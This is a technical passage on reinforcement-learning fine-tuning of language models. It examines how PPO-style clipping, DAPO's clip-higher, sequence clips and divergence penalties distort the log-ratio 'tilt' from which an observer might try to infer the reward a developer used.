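| Stage of the update | A, correct | B, correct | C, wrong | D, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reaches the clip | 1.20 | 1.06 | 0.94 | 1.04 |
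| B reaches the clip | 1.54 | 1.20 | 0.83 | 1.09 |
| No gradient remains | 1.78 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Until A reaches its bound, the update is plain policy gradient, which favours common responses. After that, A has no gradient of its own but keeps rising, because the objective still lowers C and A takes most of the probability this frees. D, a wrong answer, also becomes more likely for a while. At the end, A's log-ratio is 0.80 above those of the wrong answers and B's is 0.41 above them, so an observer would conclude that B earned about half as much as A, although they earned the same.

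Most of the steps fall between the second row and the third, and a real update is unlikely to reach the third. In the experiments in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) split each batch of responses into quarters and took one gradient step on each. The clip can take effect from the second step on, when a response's ratio has moved only because of updates on other responses.

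Zheng and colleagues also found that their method clipped about 100 times as large a fraction of tokens as GRPO did, so GRPO can have clipped at most about 1% of its tokens. The rest received the ordinary policy gradient, so the learning rate and the number of steps affect most of the accumulated log-ratio more than the clipping bounds do.

Token clips also do little to limit how much a whole response's probability changes. If each token in a 1,000-token response becomes 0.1% more likely, every ratio is far inside the bounds, but the response becomes 2.7 times as likely. If every token's ratio reached 1.2, the response's log-ratio would be 182.

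### Evidence that the clip does not bound ratios

Wang and colleagues found ratios above 4 on almost all of their benchmark tasks, even though the clip's upper bound was 1.2. They prove that a small gradient step moves an out-of-bounds ratio further out whenever the gradient of the whole objective points that way, as it did for A in the example. Similar samples with similar gradients can cause this, and so can momentum. In over a million samples, the condition held 25% to 45% of the time, depending on the task.

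They also prove that bounding the sampled action's ratio would not bound the KL divergence. With at least three actions, the policy can leave the sampled action's probability unchanged and move another action's probability towards zero, which makes the divergence arbitrarily large.

Tomar and colleagues report the same failure and cite Engstrom and colleagues (2020), who also observed it. Clipping makes large ratios less likely but does not rule them out. Tomar and colleagues attribute most of PPO's advantage to implementation details such as reward normalisation and a declining learning rate. In their control tasks, TRPO consistently beat PPO, with or without these details. The mechanism doesn't depend on network size, but these experiments used small networks and many gradient steps per batch, so they don't show how often language models exceed the bounds.

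Even an update that stayed within the bounds could favour the wrong action. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) studies a simplified PPO that samples one action, multiplies its probability by the upper bound if its reward is positive or the lower bound if it is negative, and adjusts the other probabilities to compensate. In one example, three actions have rewards of 1, 0.5 and −50 and initial probabilities of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2. After one update with ε = 0.2, the expected probability of the best action falls to 0.176, because the policy samples the second-best action three times as often as the best. In trials on this problem and a continuous one, about 30% of runs got stuck on an inferior action.

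This model uses raw rewards, so the second-best action always counts as good. If the developer subtracts the average reward, as language-model recipes do, that action's advantage turns negative once the average passes 0.5.

### PPO as mirror learning

Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, argue that PPO is sound even though it does not enforce a trust region. They rewrite its objective as the average advantage under the new policy minus a penalty, which they call a drift:

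E_π[ A ] − E_{π_t}[ max( 0, ( ρ − clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) ) · A ) ]

A drift must be zero when the policy has not moved, never be negative, and have zero gradient at the starting point. PPO's penalty meets these conditions because it is zero until a ratio leaves the bounds. Kuba and colleagues prove that any method with such a drift improves the policy at every update and converges to the maximum reward, if each update exactly maximizes its objective.

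Lascu, Šiška and Szpruch (2025), in *PPO in the Fisher–Rao geometry*, object that the clipped objective is not in general a lower bound on the improvement, so raising it does not guarantee a better policy. This is compatible with the theorem of Kuba and colleagues, which needs the exact maximum, whereas the objection concerns any policy that scores higher on the objective. The objection applies to the token ratios that developers use, but not when each response counts as a single action, because the average of ρA is then the exact gain in reward and the minimum can only reduce it.

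Neither side's argument helps an observer much. Mirror descent measures distance with a Bregman divergence, such as the KL divergence, but Kuba and colleagues stress that a drift need not be one. Beyond the clipping bounds, PPO's drift grows exactly as fast as the reward gained, so the objective is flat there. A KL penalty grows faster than the gain as the policy moves away from the optimum, so it singles out one policy. The mirror learning theorem guarantees that PPO ends up giving good answers but doesn't determine how the probability divides among them, so all four policies in the earlier table satisfy it.

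### When a clip does no harm

A clip can leave an exponential tilt intact if the objective also has a KL penalty. Huang and colleagues analyse such a method, PPO-Lite, which adds (1/η) · KL( π ‖ π_t ) to the loss and resets the reference policy after every update. With rewards between −R and R, they set the clip's interval to

[ exp(−2ηR), exp(2ηR) ]

An exact tilt multiplies each probability by exp(ηr)/Z. Both exp(ηr) and Z lie between exp(−ηR) and exp(ηR), so every ratio stays within the interval. The clipped objective is never larger than the unclipped one and equals it at the tilt, so the tilt remains the unique maximiser. Token ratios stay within the same interval. Under the tilted policy, a token's ratio is the average of exp(ηr) after that token divided by the average before it, and both averages lie between exp(−ηR) and exp(ηR).

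An upper bound of 1.2 then limits ηR to at most log(1.2)/2, or about 0.09, which is tighter than the 0.11 that the lower bound of 0.8 would allow. Each update can therefore add at most 0.18 to the log-ratio gap between the best and worst possible responses. Reaching the gap of 5 that ten exact steps with η = 0.5 produced earlier would take at least 28 updates.

For rewards of 1 and −1, an η of 0.09 means a penalty coefficient of about 11. DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of 0.001 and a reference that was usually hundreds of steps old, so it was far from the conditions under which the clip has no effect at the exact optimum.

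The clip serves a different purpose in this analysis than in PPO. The penalty determines the target, and the clip limits how much a response with a very large ratio can distort an estimate from a finite batch. Huang and colleagues conclude that clipping complements the penalty rather than replacing it, and they suggest tuning the two together, with a narrower clip for a stronger penalty. Their guarantee assumes that each update comes close to the best policy on its batch, but they leave open how to find that policy when the clip is active.

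### Sequence clips, capped weights and divergence masks

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 change what the trainer clips. Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, developed GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) because training with GRPO often collapsed on large mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their subnetworks, called experts, for each token. In a 48-layer model, about 10% of the experts activated for a given response changed after one gradient step, which made token ratios fluctuate sharply.

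GSPO uses one ratio per response, the geometric mean of its token ratios, with clip bounds of 1 − 0.0003 and 1 + 0.0004. It trained more efficiently than GRPO despite discarding far more tokens, and the Qwen team used it for its latest Qwen3 models. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed the ratio from GSPO's gradient but kept the clip. The learning curves with and without the ratio mostly overlapped, which suggests that GSPO's benefit comes from the clip.

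Because the clip uses a geometric mean, it lets the probability of a longer response change by a larger factor. A correct response stops contributing its own gradient once its log-ratio passes about 0.0004 times its number of tokens, which is 0.4 for 1,000 tokens and 4 for 10,000. The shorter response can therefore become 1.5 times as likely before the clip acts, and the longer one 55 times. If updates reached these bounds, the developer would seem to an observer to have rewarded length.

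The average can also hide large local changes. According to *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026), large shifts partway through a response may cancel out in the final ratio, and clipping a response that exceeds the bounds discards all its tokens, including those whose probabilities barely changed.

MiniMax's CISPO keeps the gradient of every token. As Lambert explains, it caps the ratio that multiplies a token's gradient and treats the capped value as a constant. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) reports that CISPO matched DAPO's performance in half the training steps on a 32-billion-parameter model. Because the cap never stops a token's probability from changing, CISPO has no penalty to invert. With enough steps on one batch, it would keep shifting probability towards above-average responses.

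Qi and colleagues argue that PPO should limit the divergence between the policy that sampled the tokens and the policy being trained, rather than the ratio of their probabilities for each token. If a token's probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01, the ratio is 100 and PPO clips it, although little probability has moved. A fall from 0.99 to 0.80 moves 0.19 of the probability, but PPO allows it because the ratio is 0.81. Their method, DPPO, drops a token's gradient only if the divergence at that point exceeds a limit and the update would push the token's ratio further from 1. The version that needs the least compute measures only the change in the sampled token's probability. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about equally well.

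Qi and colleagues tested stability on 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. DPPO came close, but CISPO collapsed, and so did a PPO variant that measured ratios against probabilities recomputed by the training software instead of those the responses were sampled with. Qi and colleagues also took an unstable method with no clip and blocked only the updates that had lowered a token's probability by 0.5 or more on a below-average response. Blocking these updates, which were at most 0.5% of the total, prevented collapse. DPPO also learned faster than GRPO in five larger experiments.

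DPPO's objective is still flat beyond its limit, so it shares PPO's problem of having many maximisers. It also permits much larger log-ratios for rare tokens. With a limit of 0.2, a token with probability 0.0001 can rise by a factor of about 2,000 in one update, which adds 7.6 to the response's log-ratio, compared with 0.18 at PPO's upper bound. *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) improves DPPO's test for whether an update increases the divergence by also counting how the other tokens' probabilities shift. This changes which gradients the trainer drops, but dropped gradients still leave no record of the size of the advantage.

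### Smooth penalties

A smooth penalty has a unique optimum, but an observer may still be unable to read the reward from it. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL*, build on an earlier method, Simple Policy Optimization (SPO), which maximises the average of

ρ · A − ( |A| / 2ε ) · (ρ − 1)²

For a single token, the best ratio is 1 + ε if the advantage is positive and 1 − ε if it is negative. The size of the advantage cancels because it multiplies both the gain and the penalty.

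Because probabilities must sum to one, the size of the advantage still affects the update, but in a misleading way. Suppose the penalty applies to whole responses with ε = 0.2, and A earns one point, B half a point, and C and D nothing. The exact optimum multiplies the probability of A by 1.24, B by 1.30, and C and D by 0.94. B gains more than A because its smaller advantage makes its penalty weaker, so someone inferring rewards from these changes would wrongly rank B above A.

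Yao and colleagues' method, DRPO, also multiplies the penalty by the token's old probability. The optimum for a single token is a fixed change in probability, up or down, again regardless of the size of the advantage. Beyond that change, DRPO's gradient reverses and pulls the probability back, whereas DPPO's would be zero. Training with DRPO was more stable and efficient across several model sizes and precision settings.

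In further tests, standard KL penalties could do worse, and Yao and colleagues recommend keeping the |A| weighting so that the limit doesn't depend on the scale of the reward. Acting on either point would make inversion harder, because the KL penalty is the limit that produces an exponential tilt, and the |A| weighting removes most of what the observer wants to measure.

Lascu and colleagues propose a penalty that an observer could invert. In a tabular policy, the penalty is proportional to the squared change in each probability, without the |A| weighting. The exact update adds a multiple of the advantage to each probability, subtracts a constant so that they sum to one, and sets any that would be negative to zero. In the example, one update could change the probabilities from 0.20, 0.01, 0.70 and 0.09 to 0.25, 0.06, 0.65 and 0.04. A and B both gain 0.05 because they earned the same reward,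 although their log-ratios are 0.22 and 1.79. The observer should therefore compare differences in probability, which add up over updates as log-ratios do under exact KL steps.

The sum is exact only until a probability reaches zero, which happens to D in the next update. A wrong chain of reasoning with probability 10⁻⁴⁶ would reach zero in the first update. The method of Lascu and colleagues performed about as well as PPO on standard reinforcement-learning tasks, and they do not claim it is better.

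## DAPO's clip-higher: how unequal bounds distort the accumulated tilt

Many recent recipes keep PPO's ratio clip but raise its upper bound. *DAPO* introduced this change, called clip-higher, with bounds of 0.8 and 1.28 instead of 0.8 and 1.2. The bounds influence how far a token's probability moves in each update, so they affect the final log-ratios whatever the reward was. Clipping may even push the log-ratios in a consistent direction when the rewards are random.

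### What DAPO changed

DAPO reports that in early runs with PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly, until the responses sampled for some prompts were nearly identical. It attributes this to the upper bound. With a bound of 1.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 in one update. For a token with probability 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above 1, so the bound never restrains it. The tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 0.2, which supports this explanation.

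With clip-higher, the rare token can rise to 0.0128 in one update. This small difference compounds over repeated updates. A token that reached the upper bound every time would need 22 updates to get from 0.01 to 0.5 under the old bound, and 16 under the new one. DAPO keeps the lower bound at 0.8 because a lower one would let updates push rare tokens towards zero.

DAPO has no KL penalty and standardises its advantages as GRPO does. It samples 16 responses for each of 512 prompts and takes 16 gradient steps on each batch.

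DAPO makes two other changes that matter for inversion. GRPO first averages the loss within each response, so a token in a long response counts for less. DAPO weights every token in a group equally, which removes one source of length dependence from the log-ratios. DAPO also discards prompts whose sampled responses are all correct or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full, so how often a prompt contributes to training depends on its success rate.

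DAPO reports scores on AIME 2024, averaged over 32 attempts, as it adds one technique after another:

| Recipe | Score |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignoring truncated responses | 36 |
| + clip-higher | 38 |
| + length penalty | 41 |
| + equal weight for every token | 42 |
| + discarding all-correct and all-wrong prompts | 50 |

Clip-higher adds two points here, which is less than one problem on a 30-problem exam. Its contribution might have been different if DAPO had added the techniques in another order.

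### Recipes that use it

*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) names several projects that adopted clip-higher, including ProRL, which uses reference resets. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds directly on DAPO and increases the advantage of rare correct answers to hard prompts. *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) lists DAPO's bounds for token ratios and bounds of 0.997 and 1.005 for whole-response ratios.

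Other recipes move the upper bound during training. ADAPO, from *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026), starts with DAPO's bounds. It increases the upper bound's distance from 1 by 5% when entropy is below its initial value and reduces it by 5% when entropy is above, keeping the bound between 1.2 and 1.32. *Adapt to Thrive! Adaptive Power-Mean Policy Optimization for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2026) also fixes the lower bound and adapts the upper one. A version that adapted both bounds performed worse, which the paper attributes to instability from larger decreases in probability.

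With recipes like these, an observer who knows the initial settings still doesn't know which bounds applied to any given update.

### The bounds as log-ratios

Bounds of 0.8 and 1.2 are equally far from 1, but their logarithms are not equally far from zero:

| Bounds | Log-ratio at lower bound | Log-ratio at upper bound | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 1.2 | −0.223 | +0.182 | −0.041 |
| 0.8 and 1.25 | −0.223 | +0.223 | 0 |
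| 0.8 and 1.28 | −0.223 | +0.247 | +0.024 |

The usual clip therefore favours decreases, and clip-higher favours increases. Exact balance would require an upper bound of 1.25. ADAPO's upper bound can cross this value in either direction during a run, so the clip can switch between favouring increases and favouring decreases.

Suppose a rare token receives random rewards, and each update takes its ratio exactly to the upper or the lower bound with equal probability. After 100 updates, its accumulated log-ratio averages −2.0 with the usual clip and +1.2 with clip-higher. Chance would move the total in a single run by about two in either direction, so the drift would be hard to see in one token but clear in an average over many.

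The usual clip leaves the token's expected probability unchanged, because the average of 0.8 and 1.2 is 1, but the token's typical log-ratio still falls. An observer who compares log-ratios will therefore see a penalty, even though the reward contained no information. With clip-higher, the expected probability grows by 4% per update.

### Two prompts with the same reward

With informative rewards, the effect of clip-higher depends on the success rate. Suppose the clip applies to whole responses and each update reaches a maximum of the clipped objective. Many policies reach that maximum, so we consider the update that changes the policy least. It multiplies the probabilities of all correct responses by one factor and those of all wrong responses by another, and stops as soon as both groups have reached their bounds.

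At a success rate of 0.6, the usual clip requires the total probability of correct responses to rise to 0.72. The total for wrong responses then falls from 0.4 to 0.28, a ratio of 0.7, so the log-ratio gap is log(1.2/0.7), or 0.54. With clip-higher, the total for correct responses must rise to 0.768. The ratio for wrong responses falls to 0.58, and the gap is 0.79.

Clip-higher makes no difference at a success rate of 0.21. Correct responses already rise by a factor of 1.75 under the usual clip, which exceeds both upper bounds, so the gap is 0.78 with either bound. Raising the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 has an effect only when the success rate is above about 0.42.

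A second update makes the distortion much larger:

| Total log-ratio gap | p = 0.21, either clip | p = 0.6, usual clip | p = 0.6, clip-higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| After one update | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| After two updates | 1.30 | 1.44 | 3.65 |

Correctness earned the same reward on both prompts, and after two updates with the usual clip, the gaps are similar. With clip-higher, an observer would conclude that a correct answer was worth almost three times as much on the easier prompt. A third update would remove all wrong answers to that prompt, because its success rate has passed 1/1.28, or 0.78.

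The example shows the direction of the distortion but not its actual size. Real updates stop far short of these maxima, so the size depends on how often the clip acts and on which tokens.

### How clipping changes entropy

Park and colleagues derive the effect of each bound on entropy. Let s be a token's surprisal (minus the logarithm of its probability) minus the policy's entropy at that point. It is positive for tokens that are rarer than average in this sense. For a small natural-gradient step, the change in entropy is proportional to

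E[ A · s ] + E[ A⁻ · s, below the lower bound ] − E[ A⁺ · s, above the upper bound ]

Here A⁺ equals the advantage when it is positive and zero otherwise, and A⁻ is the size of a negative advantage. The last two averages count only tokens whose ratios are beyond the corresponding clip bound. If those tokens are mostly rare, the lower clip increases entropy by stopping their probabilities from falling further, while the upper clip decreases entropy by stopping them from rising further. With random rewards, the first term is zero, so only the clipping terms remain.

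Park and colleagues prove this result only for positions where one token has nearly all the probability, and only after a single step on a sample of that token. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, their condition requires the dominant token to have a probability of about 0.987. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the top token had a probability of at least 0.99 at 63% of positions before training and at 86% after 360 steps. The theorem therefore covers most positions, but not the uncertain ones where the model chooses between continuations.

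Park and colleagues also trained a model with random initial weights, which assigns nearly equal probabilities to all tokens. Under random rewards, its entropy changed by less than 0.0001 over the whole run, even with much tighter clipping. By contrast, entropy fell in small pretrained Qwen, Llama and OLMo models trained with random rewards and equal bounds. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 to the loss did not change whether entropy rose or fell.

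The proof assumes a tabular policy, so Park and colleagues also tested a real network with the AdamW optimiser and genuine rewards. They took one update, copied the model and the optimiser's state, and then took the second update from that copy with no clipping, only the lower clip, only the upper clip, or both. The lower clip raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006, and the upper clip reduced it by about 0.0015. These are the effects of a single update, averaged over 18 combinations of checkpoint and batch.

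*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* compares whole runs with different bounds. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's 17,000 mathematics problems. Scores are average accuracies on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Variant | Bounds | Log-ratios at the bounds | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default GRPO | 0.8, 1.2 | −0.22, +0.18 | 0.018 | 45.0 |
| Clip-Higher | 0.8, 1.28 | −0.22, +0.25 | 0.539 | 44.0 |
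| Clip-Lower | 0.72, 1.2 | −0.33, +0.18 | 0.016 | 43.9 |
| Clip-Tighter | 0.88, 1.2 | −0.13, +0.18 | 0.047 | 42.2 |
| Clip-Free | none | none | 0.067 | 45.0 |

The starting model's entropy was about 0.37, so clip-higher raised it while every other variant reduced it. Removing both bounds had a much smaller effect than raising the upper one, probably because it also removed the lower bound, which protects rare tokens. Clipping is not the only cause of the decline, because entropy was still only 0.118 with one gradient step per batch, where clipping has no effect.

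Changing the upper bound from 1.2 to 1.28 multiplied entropy by 30 but changed the average score by only one point. The two models must therefore have very different final probabilities, even though they received the same reward and perform about equally well. Someone who interpreted both sets of log-ratios as exact tilts would infer two different rewards.

With more gradient steps per batch, entropy fell faster under the default bounds and rose faster under clip-higher. The distortion therefore depends on the number of steps as well as on the bounds. Results also vary between projects. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of reinforcement-learning runs, reports that clip-higher delayed entropy collapse but did not prevent it.

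*Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* measures the correlation between probability ratios and advantages, which is closer to what an observer needs. It split a run that clipped whole responses with unequal bounds into two branches at step 600, when clipping had become frequent. The correlation declined in the branch that kept the same bounds for all responses, but held up in the branch that switched to adaptive bounds. Because both branches started from the same checkpoint, this is good evidence that the clip itself weakened the link between a response's reward and how much its probability changed.

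### Training on random rewards

Random rewards directly test inversion because there is nothing to recover. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 0 or 1 at random with equal probability. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers instead raised it by 29.1 points. Llama and OLMo models mostly failed to improve with random rewards, and some got worse.

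The Qwen model also wrote Python code more often after training on random rewards. The share of its responses containing code rose from 65% to 95.6%, although it had no way to run the code. Responses with code were more accurate on average, so this change can explain part of the improvement.

The log-odds of a code response rose by 2.5. Five exact KL steps with η = 0.5 would have had the same effect if every code response had earned one point more than every other response. Someone comparing the two models could reasonably conclude that the developer had rewarded Python, when the reward was pure noise. Shao and colleagues also trained a model with a genuine reward for the word "python", and its share of code responses passed 99% within 20 steps. That speed distinguishes the genuine reward from noise, but an observer with only the first and last models can't measure how fast the share rose.

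Random rewards have an average advantage of zero, so without clipping the average update at the start of a batch should also be zero. Shao and colleagues proposed that clipping breaks this balance in favour of responses that the model already prefers. They tested this by removing the clip in three ways, two of which left only one gradient step per batch. None reproduced the steady rise in code use and accuracy within 650 steps. But across repeated unclipped runs with different random seeds, some improved and others got worse.

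The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work. The abstract of the 2026 revision gives clipping bias as the explanation.

### The dispute over the cause

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, disagree. They repeated the experiment with the same model and similar settings, and accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. The clip affected about 0.1% of tokens on average and never more than 0.2%. With random rewards, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in both cases. A version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs also improved with random rewards and no clipping, from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, before its gradients exploded around step 150.

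They also calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is at least 17 times as large as the clipping correction. This argument is weaker than the experiments because it compares average absolute sizes, and under random rewards the positive and negative contributions to the unclipped part largely cancel. A much smaller correction could still determine the direction of the drift if it usually has the same sign.

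Chen and colleagues offer another explanation, based on how often random rewards mislabel responses. If most of a model's responses are correct, random labels cause less damage on average and training fluctuates less, which helps explain why strong models are more stable. But in their formula, the expected damage equals the advantage that correct responses would have received from accurate rewards. Correct responses therefore get no net advantage on average, so the formula doesn't explain why accuracy should rise.

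In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attribute the gains mainly to benchmark problems in Qwen's pretraining data. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B exactly reproduced the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, both rates were zero. Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen on freshly generated arithmetic problems. Its performance improved steadily with correct rewards, while random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain.

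They also found that much of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from adapting to the chat template, the fixed text placed around each prompt. The base model was far more accurate without the template, and training largely restored that accuracy.

These explanations are partly compatible. Memorised answers could explain why a small drift helped Qwen on MATH-500, while clipping or chance could explain the drift itself. The cause of the drift matters more for inversion than the accuracy gain does. A clipping bias would push repeated runs in the same direction, so an observer who understood it could try to subtract it. But no formula based on the clipping bounds could remove chance drift, because it differs from run to run.

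Clipping can have a sizeable effect on log-ratios even when the clip fraction is only 0.1%, or about four tokens in a 4,096-token response. If the ratios of all four tokens exceed an upper bound of 1.2, they add at least about 0.73 to the response's log-ratio. With a bound of 1.28, they could add another 0.26 before the clip removed their gradients. For comparison, in the earlier example of exact steps, a whole update with η = 0.5 separated correct from wrong responses by only 0.5.

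### Which logs would allow a correction

In the idealised case of natural-gradient steps on a tabular policy, each sampled token adds a multiple of its advantage to its own score unless the clip removes its gradient. Suppose a token appears 100 times in the training samples, half with an advantage of 1 and half with −1. If the clip removes ten of the positive contributions and five of the negative ones, the remaining advantages sum to −5 instead of 0. An observer would infer a mild penalty, but could correct the error by adding back the removed contributions if they had been logged.

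This requires separate records for the upper and lower bounds. The total clip fraction in the example is 15%, which shows that some contributions are missing but not which way they pointed. Chen and colleagues point out that developers can easily monitor the clip fraction during training. A useful log would also record, for every clipped token:

- the prompt, the response and the token's position
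- the advantage and the probability ratio
- the bounds in force and the gradient step

A DAPO batch can contain more than 100 million tokens, but the clip affects so few of them that storing these records would be practical.

For the tokens that the clip did not affect, the observer would still need the learning rate and how many gradient steps each prompt contributed to. With plain policy gradient, the observer would also need the probabilities at each step, because they weight the updates. AdamW and shared weights make an exact correction impossible from these logs alone. The observer would have to rerun the training on the original samples with and without the clip and compare the results, much as Park and colleagues did for one update.

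An approximation that needs less compute would use control runs with random rewards, which *Spurious Rewards* recommends as a check on claimed improvements. Someone with the training code could train several copies of the base model on random rewards, using the original bounds and number of steps, and average their log-ratios. The average would estimate the tilt that the algorithm produces without any information from the reward, and the spread between copies would show how much is due to chance. The estimate would be imperfect because genuine rewards push different tokens to the bounds than random ones do.

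## Token-level advantages and tool use: when the accumulated sum is not a reward

An update can treat each token, rather than the whole response, as an action. Exact KL steps on tokens add up in the same way as exact steps on whole responses, but the total for a token is a sum of advantages under all the policies the run passed through, not a reward, so it depends on the training path. Adding these totals over all the tokens of a complete response removes most of this dependence if the steps are small and nothing random happens between tokens.

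### The value of an unfinished response

Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Policy Optimization*, set out the definitions. A state s is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. Its value V^π(s) is the average final reward if policy π completes the response from there. Adding token a to s always produces the same longer text s′, so the action value Q^π(s, a) is simply V^π(s′). The token's advantage is the change in value that it causes:

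A^π(s, a) = V^π(s′) − V^π(s)

Over a complete response, the intermediate values cancel, so the advantages sum to R(x, y) − V^π(x), the final reward minus the policy's average reward on the prompt.

Suppose the four responses from the earlier example are two tokens long. The first token is either "Factor", with probability 0.20, or "Guess", with probability 0.80. "Factor" always leads to A, which is correct. After "Guess", the second token determines whether the response is B (correct), C or D (both wrong). The value is 1 after "Factor" but only 0.01/0.80 = 0.0125 after "Guess". The overall success rate is 0.21, so "Factor" has an advantage of 0.79 and "Guess" has an advantage of −0.1975. The token that completes B has an advantage of 0.9875, so the advantages of B's two tokens also sum to 0.79.

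GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, but token-level advantages still matter. Averaged over the possible continuations after a token, the response's advantage is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(x), which differs from the token's own advantage by an amount that depends only on the state. *The Cancellation Hypothesis in Critic-Free RL* (2026) reports that the sign of a response's advantage poorly predicts whether its individual tokens become more likely. Compared with training only on successful responses, GRPO changed the probabilities of formatting tokens much less and concentrated its changes on reasoning tokens.

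### How token updates add up

The exact token-level update is

π_{t+1}(a | s) = π_t(a | s) · exp( η A^{π_t}(s, a) ) / Z_t(s)

and T of these updates give

log π_T(a | s) − log π_base(a | s) = η Σ_t A^{π_t}(s, a) − Σ_t log Z_t(s)

The advantages in this sum change during training even if the reward doesn't, because the policy gets better at completing responses. In the first update of the example, the advantage of "Factor" exceeds that of "Guess" by 0.99. This difference shrinks as the model learns to choose B after "Guess", and by the tenth update with η = 0.5 it is 0.47. After ten updates, the accumulated log-ratios of the two tokens differ by 4.11. One large update with η = 5 would have produced a difference of 4.94 from the same reward and total step size.

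For complete responses, the advantages within each update cancel down to the reward. Zhang derives the result:

log( π_{t+1}(y | x) / π_t(y | x) ) = η ( R(x, y) − V^{π_t}(x) ) − Σ_s log Z_t(s)

The last sum runs over the states that the response passes through. A response-level tilt subtracts a single normaliser for the whole prompt, but here each response subtracts its own total. The two updates agree only if that total is the same for every response to the prompt. It isn't in the example, because A has no choice to make after its first token, while the other responses pass through an uncertain one. The final log-ratios are:

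| Response | Reward | Response-level steps, total size 5 | Ten token-level steps, η = 0.5 | One token-level step, η = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.54 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| B | 1 | 1.54 | 1.39 | 0.60 |
| C, D | 0 | −3.46 | −3.61 | −4.40 |

After the single large step, B's margin over a wrong answer is 84% of A's, although A and B earned the same reward. The log-ratios can even rank the rewards in the wrong order. If A had earned only 0.9, its log-ratio would still be higher than B's.

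After ten smaller steps, B's margin is 97% of A's. For small η, log Z_t(s) is about η²/2 times the variance of the advantages at that state, so halving η and doubling the number of updates roughly halves the total error. A hundred steps with η = 0.05 would leave A and B about 0.02 apart. The mismatch between token-level and response-level updates is therefore minor in a run of many small exact steps, as long as the observer examines complete responses.

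### Soft advantages

Token log-ratios have a precise meaning if training reaches the response-level target exactly. Zhang proves that they are then soft advantages. The soft value of a state is

F(s) = β log E[ exp( R/β ) | s ]

where the average is over completions by the reference policy. Soft values give more weight to rare successes than ordinary values do. With β = 0.2, which corresponds to the total step size of 5 in the table, the soft value after "Guess" is 0.21, although the base model succeeds from there only 1.25% of the time. The theorem says that

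β log( π(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) ) = F(s′) − F(s)

In the example, this is 0.31 for "Factor", −0.48 for "Guess", and 0.79 for the token that completes B. The developer gave no reward for either first token, and −0.48 reflects only the base model's poor prospects after "Guess". An observer who read these numbers as per-token rewards would wrongly conclude that the developer had penalised "Guess". The values for B's two tokens sum to 0.31, the same as for A.

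The theorem requires that reward comes only at the end, that the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state, and that the policy fits the target on every possible response. Zhang warns that the log-ratios of a policy partway through training may not satisfy the equations that link these values.

An observer cannot detect this problem from the two policies alone, because any trained policy is exactly optimal for its own implicit reward, and its token log-ratios are the soft advantages for that reward. The last column of the table is what perfect training would produce if the developer had given B less reward than A.

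Calculating action values also requires the value of each state. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, write the action value as β times the log-ratio plus the state's value, and train a separate output of the network to predict that value. Without that output, an observer can compare tokens only within the same state.

*Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the network's logits as action values, so the log of the sum of their exponentials is the state's value. Its loss squares one error for the whole response. When the errors at individual tokens are added, all the state values cancel except the one at the end of the prompt. At a perfect fit, that value equals the log-partition function log Z(x), the constant that normally prevents comparisons between prompts. Anyone with the weights could compute it directly from the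 logits. This doesn't work for most other training methods, because adding a constant to all the logits in a state leaves the probabilities unchanged.

### Bellman Policy Optimization and KLPO

Song and colleagues found a way to train towards the token-level target without estimating the value of every unfinished response. Their method relies on the fact that log Z_t(s) equals the KL divergence from the old next-token distribution to the new one. Every response then satisfies

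Σ_s [ log( π_{t+1}(a | s) / π_t(a | s) ) + KL( π_t(· | s) ‖ π_{t+1}(· | s) ) ] = η ( R(x, y) − V^{π_t}(x) )

The exact form of Bellman Policy Optimization (BPO) minimises the squared difference between the two sides. Song and colleagues prove that its only optimum is the token-level mirror-descent step.

An observer can use the same equation to undo one exact update by adding the KL divergences along a response to its log-ratio. This requires only the two models' next-token distributions at each position and no further sampling. For the single large step in the example, the divergence is 2.37 at the first token and 0.98 after "Guess". The total is 1.58 + 2.37 = 3.95 for A and 0.60 + 2.37 + 0.98 = 3.95 for B, consistent with their equal rewards.

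The correction works for only one update at a time, as with Kimi k1.5's loss. Applying it to the first and last policies of the ten-step run makes B's reward look 20% larger than A's, which is a worse error than leaving the log-ratios uncorrected.

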